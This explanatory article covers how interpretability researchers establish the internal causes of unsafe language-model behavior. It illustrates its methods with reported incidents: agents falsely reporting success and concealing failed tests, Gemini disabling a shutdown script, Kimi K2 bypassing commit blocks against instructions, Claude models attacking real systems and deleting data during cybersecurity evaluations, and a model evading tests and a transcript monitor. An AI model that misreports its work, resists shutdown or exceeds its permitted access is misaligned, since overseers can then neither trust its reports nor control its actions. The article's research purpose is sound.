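# What evidence establishes the internal cause of an unsafe model behavior

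## Language model components and three kinds of causal question

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Chat assistants and AI agents run on such models, which sometimes behave unsafely. A model might comply with a harmful request (for example, to write a phishing email), deceive the person it is talking to, or, as an agent with access to files and tools, recklessly delete a database that nobody asked it to touch. Finding the internal cause of such behavior means identifying which of the model's computations led to it. This is hard even though engineers can read every number inside the network, because many of the numbers that correlate with the behavior may have done nothing to cause it.

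*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for explaining a model's output by whether they attribute it to parts of the input, examples in the training data, or components inside the model. The model may have written the phishing email only because the user claimed to run security training for a bank. The training data may also have held plenty of persuasive marketing copy and few examples of refusing such requests. Both explanations can be true, and they still leave open how this trained model got from the prompt to the email. That question is about activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes along the way.

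### From tokens to a next-token distribution

ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors are transformers, a type of network whose layout makes it fairly convenient to take apart. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one. That vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (often "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its output to the vector it has read instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, layer $\ell$ computes

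$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the vectors for all token positions after layer $\ell$. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; the layers pass information along by writing to it and reading from it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

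The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. For position $t$, a head computes a query vector from the activation there and compares it with key vectors from position $t$ and every earlier position. A function called softmax turns the comparison scores into attention weights $A_{t,t'}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds this vector to the residual stream at position $t$:

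$$W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}.$$

The attention weights determine which positions the information comes from. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are fixed by training, determine what the head copies and how it writes it. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if the word "phishing" in the middle of a prompt affects the first word of the reply, at least one head must have carried that influence.

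After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits $s_w$, and softmax makes them into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}.$$

The program that runs the model draws the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Newer models vary the parts. In DeepSeek-V3, for instance, the feed-forward part is a mixture of experts, in which only some of many smaller networks run on a given token. Their output still goes into the residual stream.

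The last activation equals the initial vector plus everything the layers added, apart from a rescaling step (layer normalization) that the formula leaves out. This sum is not enough to determine how much each component caused a behavior, because later layers compute their outputs from what earlier layers added. If we delete the term that a head in layer 5 contributed, the terms from layer 6 onward may change too.

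### Directions and SAE latents

An investigator has to specify which component might be the cause, and single neurons are poor candidates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads. There is even less reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to have its own meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same behavior.

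Researchers therefore often work with directions, lines in activation space along which they suppose some property varies. If $\phi$ is a unit vector along such a line, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the property is present in activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should strengthen or weaken the property. The idea that models encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single line captures. They also caution that a direction steering a model toward or away from refusing harmful requests may be only one of several internal representations of refusal.

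To find a direction for refusal, one has to think of refusal first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields candidates without such a guess. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}} z, \qquad \text{minimizing } \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

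The first term of the objective penalizes a poor reconstruction $\hat h$, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, is an SAE latent. Many papers use the word "feature" instead, but it has several other meanings in the field. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. The reason is a second hypothesis, superposition, according to which an activation represents more properties than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles and overlap slightly.

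The rewriting loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which the output of an SAE with 16 million latents replaced the true activations in OpenAI's GPT-4. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE's latents also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. So when an investigator finds no refusal latent in an SAE, that is a fact about the SAE and may reveal nothing about the model.

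### Seeing, doing and looking back

A component here means any such part of the model (a head, a layer, a neuron, a direction or a latent). The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, which help clarify what it means for a component to have caused a refusal or the lack of one. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) illustrates them with examples from medicine. From lowest to highest, the levels are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association questions are about what one observation implies about another, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Intervention questions are about what happens if someone acts, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions look back at a single case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.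 Evidence from one level, however much of it there is, cannot by itself answer a question from a higher level.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the three levels to refusal in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about model internals. At the level of association, an investigator runs the model on many prompts, records the activations $h$ at some layer and notes whether the model refused ($y=1$) or complied ($y=0$). If $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, that layer helps predict refusal, but this doesn't show what causes it. For example, an earlier layer might encode that a prompt mentions weapons, and that information might reach both the component under study and, by a separate route, the computations that produce refusal. The component would then predict refusal very well without contributing to it.

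To break that tie with an intervention, the investigator overwrites the activation with a chosen value $\tilde h$, lets the rest of the model compute as usual, and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary refusal rate $p(y)$. The word "do" means that the value was set rather than observed. If the two rates differ, changing this layer changes refusal rates, for these prompts and this kind of change. Joshi and colleagues stress that such a result does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or guarantee the same effect on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The overall rate also does not show what happens on any particular prompt. If the change raises refusals from 40 to 70 percent of prompts, the model still complies with 30 percent, and the prompt in the incident report may be one of them.

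The counterfactual question is about that one prompt. The model received $x_0$, computed $h_0$ and complied. Would it have refused if the activation had been $\tilde h$ instead? This kind of question is almost impossible to answer for patients because, as Pearl remarks, nobody can rerun a treated patient without the drug. Anyone who has a model's weights can rerun the model, so Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls counterfactuals easy to obtain in neural networks. Joshi and colleagues, who now include Mueller, are more cautious and hold that most counterfactual claims about models remain unverifiable in practice, because the investigator must not only overwrite an activation but also specify what stays fixed.

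A good part of this disagreement goes away once one separates the computation from the dice. From prompt to logits a language model is deterministic, and chance enters only in the drawing of each token. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, write that draw as

$$w = \arg\max_v\,(s_v + U_v),$$

where the $U_v$ are independent random numbers from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. A true counterfactual then keeps the random numbers of the original run and changes only the activation.

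The method of drawing tokens can change the answer to a question about a particular run. Suppose the model opens its reply to the phishing request with either "I" (the start of "I can't help with that") or "Subject" (the start of the email), with probabilities of 10 and 90 percent, and a change at one layer moves these to 60 and 40. A fresh draw after the change gives a refusal 60 percent of the time. But the logged run began with "Subject", which rules out the random numbers that would have given "I" before the change. Under the Gumbel scheme, the chance that this run would have become a refusal is therefore $(0.6-0.1)/0.9$, or about 56 percent. Under another scheme with the same probabilities before and after the change, it could be as high as $0.6/0.9$, or about 67 percent. Fresh runs can't show which figure is right, because both schemes produce refusals at the same rate.

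Rerunning the model with the changed activation therefore answers the counterfactual question for the next-token probabilities on a given prompt. For a reply that involved chance, the investigator also needs the random numbers, or an assumption about how they arose. The caution of Joshi and colleagues applies most strongly to claims about concepts. Before an investigator can test "Had the model recognized the request as harmful, it would have refused" by rerunning the model, someone has to show which change to the activations amounts to recognizing harm.

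### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

A component is sufficient for a behavior if putting it into the relevant state produces the behavior where it would otherwise not occur. For example, if overwriting one activation turns compliance into refusal, the new value was sufficient for refusal in that setting. A component is necessary if removing that state stops the behavior where it would otherwise occur. Mueller illustrates the difference with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Each rock was sufficient to break the bottle, but neither was necessary, because the other would have broken it anyway. A cause can also be necessary without being sufficient. A car needs fuel to run, but it won't start with a full tank if the battery is dead.

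Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy. Engineers can often remove a sizable part of a trained model with little loss of performance, and researchers have found backup heads, which take over when someone disables the head that normally performs the task. An investigator who switches off one component, sees no change and concludes that it played no part may be wrong, because another component may have been able to produce the same effect. It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller concedes that parallel causes in a network usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect of its own, and that nobody had yet documented a case in a large language model where removing either of two causes alone changes nothing.

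Measurements of necessity and sufficiency can also give different results. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares the order in which models listed three reasons for their answers with how necessary and how sufficient each reason proved when the experimenters intervened. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the correlation between stated order and necessity scores was nearly the same in two tasks, at 0.571 and 0.573. The correlation with sufficiency scores was 0.273 in one task and 0.698 in the other, a difference that testing only for necessity would have missed.

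A model's stated reasons and an investigator's diagnosis are both explanations, and either can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. If a colleague arrives late and blames a delayed train, the explanation is plausible, and someone could confirm that the train was delayed. But it is unfaithful if the colleague had overslept and would have missed that train anyway. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it, and takes the explanation for the system's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

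They therefore argue that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, since raters who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but learn nothing about what the model did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns tools that put activations into words, concludes that a check of faithfulness must be able to refute the explanation, so it has to examine what would happen if the state the explanation describes were different.

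An explanation short enough for a person to read can't be perfectly faithful, because it leaves something out and so will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to estimate it for a particular model, task and range of inputs. An account of why a model refuses requests for phishing emails may be faithful enough for those requests but fail when the same requests are made in another language.

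## Stating the causal claim before testing it

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant to repair a function so that its tests pass. The assistant edits the code, runs the tests, sees one fail, and reports that the work is done. It doesn't mention the failure, though it does on other runs of similar tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reviews several earlier studies of real agents that claimed actions they had never performed or successes they had never achieved.

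To make a causal claim that a test could refute, the investigator has to specify what counts as the behavior, what to compare it with, which prompts the claim covers, which component is the suspected cause, how to intervene on it, and what number to estimate. The question "Why did the model do that?" is too vague to test, because an answer like "it wanted to hide its mistake" is compatible with almost any result.

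### From a question to a number

Even scoring the behavior takes some care. In the pilot experiment of *Truthgate* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked as a coding agent on tasks whose tests could not all pass. In one batch of 12 runs, a label based only on the logged actions marked nine as false reports of success, but in all nine the agent had edited the contradictory test and disclosed the edit. Under the grading rules of *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, a test the agent never saw can prove a claim of success false, but it can't prove that the agent knew the claim was false. For the imaginary assistant, then, "concealment" should mean that it saw a test fail after its last edit and left the failure out of a report that was supposed to include it.

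The grading method also affects how much misalignment a study finds. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored one set of model responses for misaligned content. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on which model judged the responses and whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted.

The investigator next chooses which runs to compare with the concealing runs. Closely matched runs in which the same test failed and the assistant said so are a better choice than runs in which every test passed. If every test passed, the activations will differ from those in the concealing runs in everything related to failure, and the search will probably find components that respond to a failed test. From here on, a behavior run is one that shows the unsafe behavior, and a contrast run is a matched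 run that does not.

The two prompts may differ very little. When the *Truthgate* prompt included the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", all 12 runs reported the failure. Without it, four of 12 runs declared the task done, although all four disclosed the problem. Six of the 12 runs without the sentence also included a warning that a "not done" would block a release. Two of the four cases occurred with the warning and two without it, but with only six runs in each group, a fairly large effect of pressure could have gone unnoticed.

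The remaining choices go into the estimand, which Joshi and colleagues define as the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For the assistant it could be

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\,p(\text{conceal} \mid do(h := h^{\text{contrast}}),\, x) - p(\text{conceal} \mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, $h$ is the activation at a stated layer and token position, and $h^{\text{contrast}}$ is the activation from the matched contrast run. The estimator is the procedure that approximates $\tau$, such as rerunning 200 prompts 30 times each with and without the replacement.

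The formula uses probabilities, and a count of false answers in finished reports can give a different impression because it depends partly on the sampling settings. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two open-weight models a log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The models sometimes answered falsely even when they gave the true answer the higher probability. Sampling settings often exclude unlikely tokens, but here they left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false.

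A complete claim might be that, on Python repair tasks where one visible test cannot pass, replacing the layer-20 activation just before the report with the one from the contrast run lowers the concealment rate by at least 20 percentage points. A drop of five points would refute it. The investigator should write the claim down before looking at the results and test it on prompts that weren't used to choose layer 20, because someone who searches thousands of components will find a few that fit by luck.

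### What each stronger claim adds

The estimand above supports one kind of claim about a component. Investigators often want to make a stronger claim, and the table lists the usual ones roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | In the example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The activation predicts whether the report will conceal the failure | Prediction no better than chance on new prompts |
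| The component contributes | Changing the activation changes the concealment rate | No change in the rate |
| It is sufficient | Its state from a behavior run produces concealment in a contrast run | The assistant still reports the failure |
| It is necessary | Without that state, concealment stops | Concealment continues |
| It carries the effect | A prompt change alters concealment by way of this component | The prompt change works just as well with the component held fixed |
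| It is the only cause | No separate component could account for the behavior | A different component produces the same effect |
| It means what its label says | The component represents, say, "the user doesn't know" | It responds just as strongly to something else, such as short reports |

The order is loose because a component can, for instance, be labeled correctly without being the only cause. Showing that a component contributes to the behavior, and is not merely present, requires an intervention, for the reasons given in the previous section. If the intervention reduces concealment only from 40 to 37 percent, the component contributes, but it would be odd to call it the explanation.

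To test sufficiency, the investigator copies the activation from the behavior run into the contrast run (an insertion patch). To test necessity, the investigator copies the activation from the contrast run into the behavior run (a removal patch). Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both, but they classify necessity as a counterfactual claim, which average rates cannot establish.

A component carries an effect, and is called a mediator, if something upstream changes the component and that change alters the outcome. In this case, the missing sentence in the prompt would change the component, which would then change the report. An investigator could show that a component is sufficient for concealment without learning whether the missing sentence acts through it.

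A successful patch supports the claim that a set of components has a given effect, but calling that set "the mechanism" also claims that no other set has it. An automated search returns one working set, and the search's starting point may affect which one it finds. To rule out other sets, the investigator has to state what range of alternatives the search covered.

A direction can be mislabeled in a way that patching will not reveal. If the honest reports in the data are also formal, a direction found by comparing honest with dishonest reports could equally well be labeled "formality". Joshi and colleagues therefore apply each label to a direction together with the set of contrasts that produced it. Testing the label requires new examples in which honesty and formality do not occur together, such as curt but honest reports and long, polite, misleading ones.

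### Three explanations of a concealed failure

The assistant might conceal the failure because it intends to deceive the user. It might have misread "report when done" as a request for a one-line status. Or it might be imitating the dozen earlier reports in the conversation that end with "all tests pass". Each explanation leads to a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | The user has already seen the test log | In a separate session, the model says what the instruction requires | Earlier reports in the conversation list failures |
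|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | Concealment falls | It says to report failures | Little change |
| Misread instruction | Little change | It often says a short status is enough | Little change |
| Imitation | Little change | It says to report failures | Concealment falls |

We need to define "intent" before we can use it to predict anything. Shkolnikov describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deceit, though nothing in the system selects the false report for its effect on anyone. By a usable definition, an assistant intends to deceive if it conceals more when concealment could mislead the reader. Shkolnikov tested this with a simulated trading agent reporting to a manager called Amy. When Amy did not already know about the inside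 tip, the models' preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did. With positively worded questions the differences were 59 and 25 points, and with negatively worded ones they were 8 and 1. The reader's knowledge therefore has an effect, but its size depends heavily on how the question is worded.

Misreading instructions has explained unsafe model behavior before. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind team's study of a task in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

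That result fits confusion well, but a clear order can also stop deliberate misconduct, so a useful second test is to ask the model separately what the instruction requires. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes this test on Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to commit a file to a code library full of old errors that blocked the commit. In 13 percent of runs, it bypassed the block, despite instructions not to. When the investigators described the situation in the third person, the model never said that it was right to leave the errors alone, which is evidence against a misunderstanding. The workarounds also became rarer as the number of errors fell, as one would expect if the model was avoiding work. The investigators then let it choose how broadly a reviewer would look, and found no sign that it steered the reviewer away from its workaround. They give this result little weight because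 the model may have recognized the test or failed to understand it.

Imitation is a plausible cause because everything a model writes becomes part of its next input. In a guessing game, Shkolnikov let the models pick an option at random and left that choice in the conversation. Their later answers followed it in about 99 percent of cases. In the trading scenario, a prompt that spelled out the concealment tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with a prompt that supplied only a motive. One false "all tests pass" early in a session may therefore make another much more likely. To distinguish imitation from a misreading that good examples would correct, the investigator can fill the conversation with reports of failures and then give the assistant a task on which every test passes. The assistant should report a failure that didn't happen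 only if it is imitating the earlier reports.

So far, all the evidence comes from prompts. Suppose the investigator also finds a direction inside the model whose removal cuts concealment from 40 to 10 percent. All three explanations are consistent with that result, because the direction might represent the user's ignorance, a reading of the instruction, or the pattern of earlier reports. To connect the two kinds of evidence, the investigator repeats each prompt edit while holding the activation along that direction at its value before the edit. If telling the assistant that the user has seen the log normally lowers concealment, but no longer does so with the direction held fixed, then the direction carries the effect of the user's knowledge. That would be evidence for intent in the narrow sense defined above. It would not establish where the strategy came from, since the model could have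 learned it from its training data.

### Identification assumptions

Even this experiment depends on conditions that its result does not test. An estimand is identified when every explanation compatible with the evidence implies the same value for it. Identification assumptions are the conditions that rule out explanations implying a different value. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the chosen components cover all the causal routes, the patch does not activate a route that is inactive in ordinary runs, and the score measures the property of interest.

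If the drop from 40 to 10 percent appears again on new prompts, that is a good validation score. But removing the direction may just make reports longer, and longer reports tend to list every test. More prompts of the same kind can't distinguish this explanation from an intent to conceal, because both predict the same drop. Fixing the length of the report and checking whether the drop remains would help distinguish them. If the drop disappears, the evidence still supports the claim that the direction contributes to concealment, but no longer supports the label "intent to conceal".

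Explaining a behavior with SAE latents assumes that the dictionary has recovered the units the model itself uses. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Steering with a latent may work well even if it isn't one of those units, so successful steering doesn't establish that it is.

Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions their inference depends on. They ask interpretability researchers to write a section in which they say whether a claim is causal, number the assumptions behind it, give a test or possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They concede that the section could become boilerplate.

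### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues checked how often papers word their claims more strongly than the evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned each two levels on Pearl's scale, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording asserted. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, did the main coding under human oversight. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5 percent had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method allowed. In a typical case, a paper described a patching result as "the circuit".

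This figure is uncertain because it depends on how the claims are coded. When seven language models repeated the coding, their agreement on the level of claim the wording made was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. The share of claims coded as overstated ranged from 34 to 66 percent across the models. Hedges did not lower a claim's level, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The codebook also puts "encodes" at the highest, counterfactual level, but the paper's checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrasing, the figure fell to 47 percent. They warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

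Lin and Liu looked for stated assumptions instead. Two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. But they worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and an abstract is unlikely to show whether a paper has such a section. A smaller audit of ten papers provides better evidence because its single coder also searched the main text. None of the ten had a dedicated section, six discussed assumptions in part and four did not state any. Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, so they don't offer the result as an estimate for the field.

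In the larger audit, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers appeared to use a validation score in place of an argument for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders' agreement on this question was only moderate (0.43 on a similar scale). Both audits make it plausible that the problem is common, but they don't measure its frequency.

### Is a useful result enough?

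Some researchers think this is the wrong requirement. Nanda reports that the DeepMind interpretability team has given up on complete reverse-engineering and now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen to track a goal that matters. In his main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behavior appeared about 8 percent of the time. They had repaired the evaluation without first proving that they had found the model's only representation of being tested.

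Nanda also cites his own team's experience as a caution. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, but learned more once it tried them on tasks. It had expected classifiers built on SAE latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Nanda thinks understanding can itself be the proxy task if the researcher derives a prediction from a hypothesis and then tests it.

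Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Nanda partly concedes this, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions like "I should lie now". It would score well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a strategic liar.

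How much this disagreement matters depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants fewer concealed test failures in one product can steer the model and keep counting the failures. For that purpose, it is enough that the component contributes. The 8 percent figure is valuable evidence that the original tests were missing something. But anyone who reads it as the rate at which the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test is assuming that the subtraction removed the suspicion and did nothing else that made misbehavior more likely. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a documented behavior can justify monitoring and further investigation, but a safety argument that has to hold in unfamiliar conditions needs evidence about the cause.

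## What prompt edits, replayed transcripts and activation readings show

The first experiments in an investigation usually leave the inside of the model alone, because text is the easiest thing to edit. Take the coding assistant that hid a failed test. The investigator adds or deletes one sentence in the prompt, reruns the model many times, and counts how often it still hides the failure. This procedure is called resampling. If $\hat p_1$ is the rate of concealment in $n_1$ edited runs and $\hat p_0$ the rate in $n_0$ unedited ones, the estimated effect and its standard error are

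$$\hat\Delta = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n_0}}.$$

With 30 runs in each condition and rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points, so an effect smaller than about 25 points is hard to tell from chance.

An agent may go wrong only after hundreds of actions, and rerunning the whole task could take a day. The investigator can instead replay the transcript by keeping everything up to a chosen action, editing something there, and letting the model continue. A second model usually simulates the tools' responses so that the replay doesn't repeat a real attack. Unlike a fresh run, a replay tests only what the model does after the chosen action. If the first bad decision came at action 60, replays from action 1,400 can show whether the model carries on, but not why it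 began. Even a thousand replays of one transcript don't show whether the result holds for other transcripts.

Because the investigator chose the edit, a difference beyond chance in how often the behavior occurs is an effect of the edit, but it could come from anything the edit changed. For example, a sentence telling the assistant that the user has seen the test log also lengthens the prompt and draws attention to the log, so a careful investigator also tries a sentence of similar length on another subject.

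The result does not show which component carries the effect, because attention heads can spread the difference to every later position, and almost any component may then compute something different. On the ladder of claims in the previous section, the investigator has shown that a circumstance contributes but has not yet identified a component.

### Four incidents and a withdrawn inference

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and in August it found a fourth. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves finding hidden data on a practice network. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Two of the incidents produced the clearest experiments. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and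 a system that installed it leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a company's database. In the other, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, taking and deleting user data.

Before each action, these models write a passage of reasoning called a chain of thought. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that the internet was a simulation. In July, Anthropic inferred that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, which made the incidents look closer to operational failures than to misalignment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, withdrew that inference. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

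A transcript alone does not show how a sentence like "this is a simulated internet" is connected to the model's next action. The sentence may report a belief that guided the action. It may itself have made the action more likely, since the model reads its own reasoning before it picks each later token. Or the model may have been about to act anyway, and the sentence only supplies a justification.

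Replays can help separate them. In one incident, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system, recognized the company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays. The original stop may therefore have been luck, and the transcript alone doesn't establish that the model stops once it sees that a target is real. The researchers then wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. The model backed off every time when the inserted text stated that the situation was real, never when it stated that the situation was a simulation, and 14 percent of the time when the text was neutral. So a stated belief can have a large effect on what this model does next, at least when someone else has inserted it. The 14 percent figure is a fairer baseline than the 5.5 percent from the untouched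 transcript, because adding any text may have made the model slightly more likely to stop.

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of a real network. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation and asked whether the output came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs real. In its original chain of thought, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled the evidence as real in three cases, or 1 percent. It had attributed 72 percent to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

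These percentages are not quite comparable, because the fresh copies had to answer and the original run did not. This hardly affects the comparison, since even when the original run took a position, it called the evidence real less than 2 percent of the time. A bigger difference is that the fresh copies had not seen the prompt, including its statement that there was no internet access. A sensible reader of that prompt would also lean toward thinking it was a simulation at first. Context clearly changed how the model read the evidence, but some of that change may have been reasonable, so the 78-point gap does not measure bias alone.

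Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of its answers. By action 250 the figure had dropped to about 15 percent, even though the model had seen more of the real internet by then. The figure fell to nearly zero after the first compaction (replacing an overlong transcript with a summary) and rose to about 40 percent after the second. The contents of the summary probably had a large effect on the answers.

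The answers also depended on who was asking. Acknowledgment of possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56 percent of cases it went back to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7 percent it stopped or limited its actions. At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of a settled belief, but the answers don't show which ones are honest. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

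A model can also make the mistake Anthropic made in July. The company ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, a model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behavior after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when the transcript included the chain of thought, and about 50 percent when it didn't.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

The most informative experiment measured both the model's words and its actions. Anthropic replayed the transcript from action 58, where Mythos 5 was still looking around, and from action 67, where it was about to commit to the attack. Each time, Anthropic edited the preceding output to make the network look either more real or more obviously simulated, then let the model take five more turns.

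At action 67, the realism cues raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11 percent to 88 percent. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. At action 58, the model acted outside the sandbox in between 74 and 89 percent of replays, whatever the cue. In some replays, it noted that the target seemed real and went ahead anyway.

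If the stated belief had controlled the behavior, a 77-point shift in the belief should have changed the behavior too. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the July explanation. The model's beliefs could still matter, because "the target might be real" is a weak statement, and a model that stops only when it is nearly certain the target is real would behave the same way. Another measure of belief also moved much less. When Anthropic asked the model at the end of the replayed turns whether it might be affecting real people or systems, the realism cues raised acknowledgment only from 10 to 17 percent, with overlapping error bars.

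One cue did deter the model: a line Anthropic added to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line present, the model never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. Anthropic is encouraged that the model avoided a target it had been told was real, but worried that no weaker cue worked. The model may need near-certainty before it stops. It may also have stopped because this cue differs in kind from the weaker ones, since it gives the model a conclusion instead of evidence and, by denying that the host is a replica, comes close to ruling the host out of scope.

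Reminders about scope had a separate effect. Anthropic inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's turns came between that message and the decision.

| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

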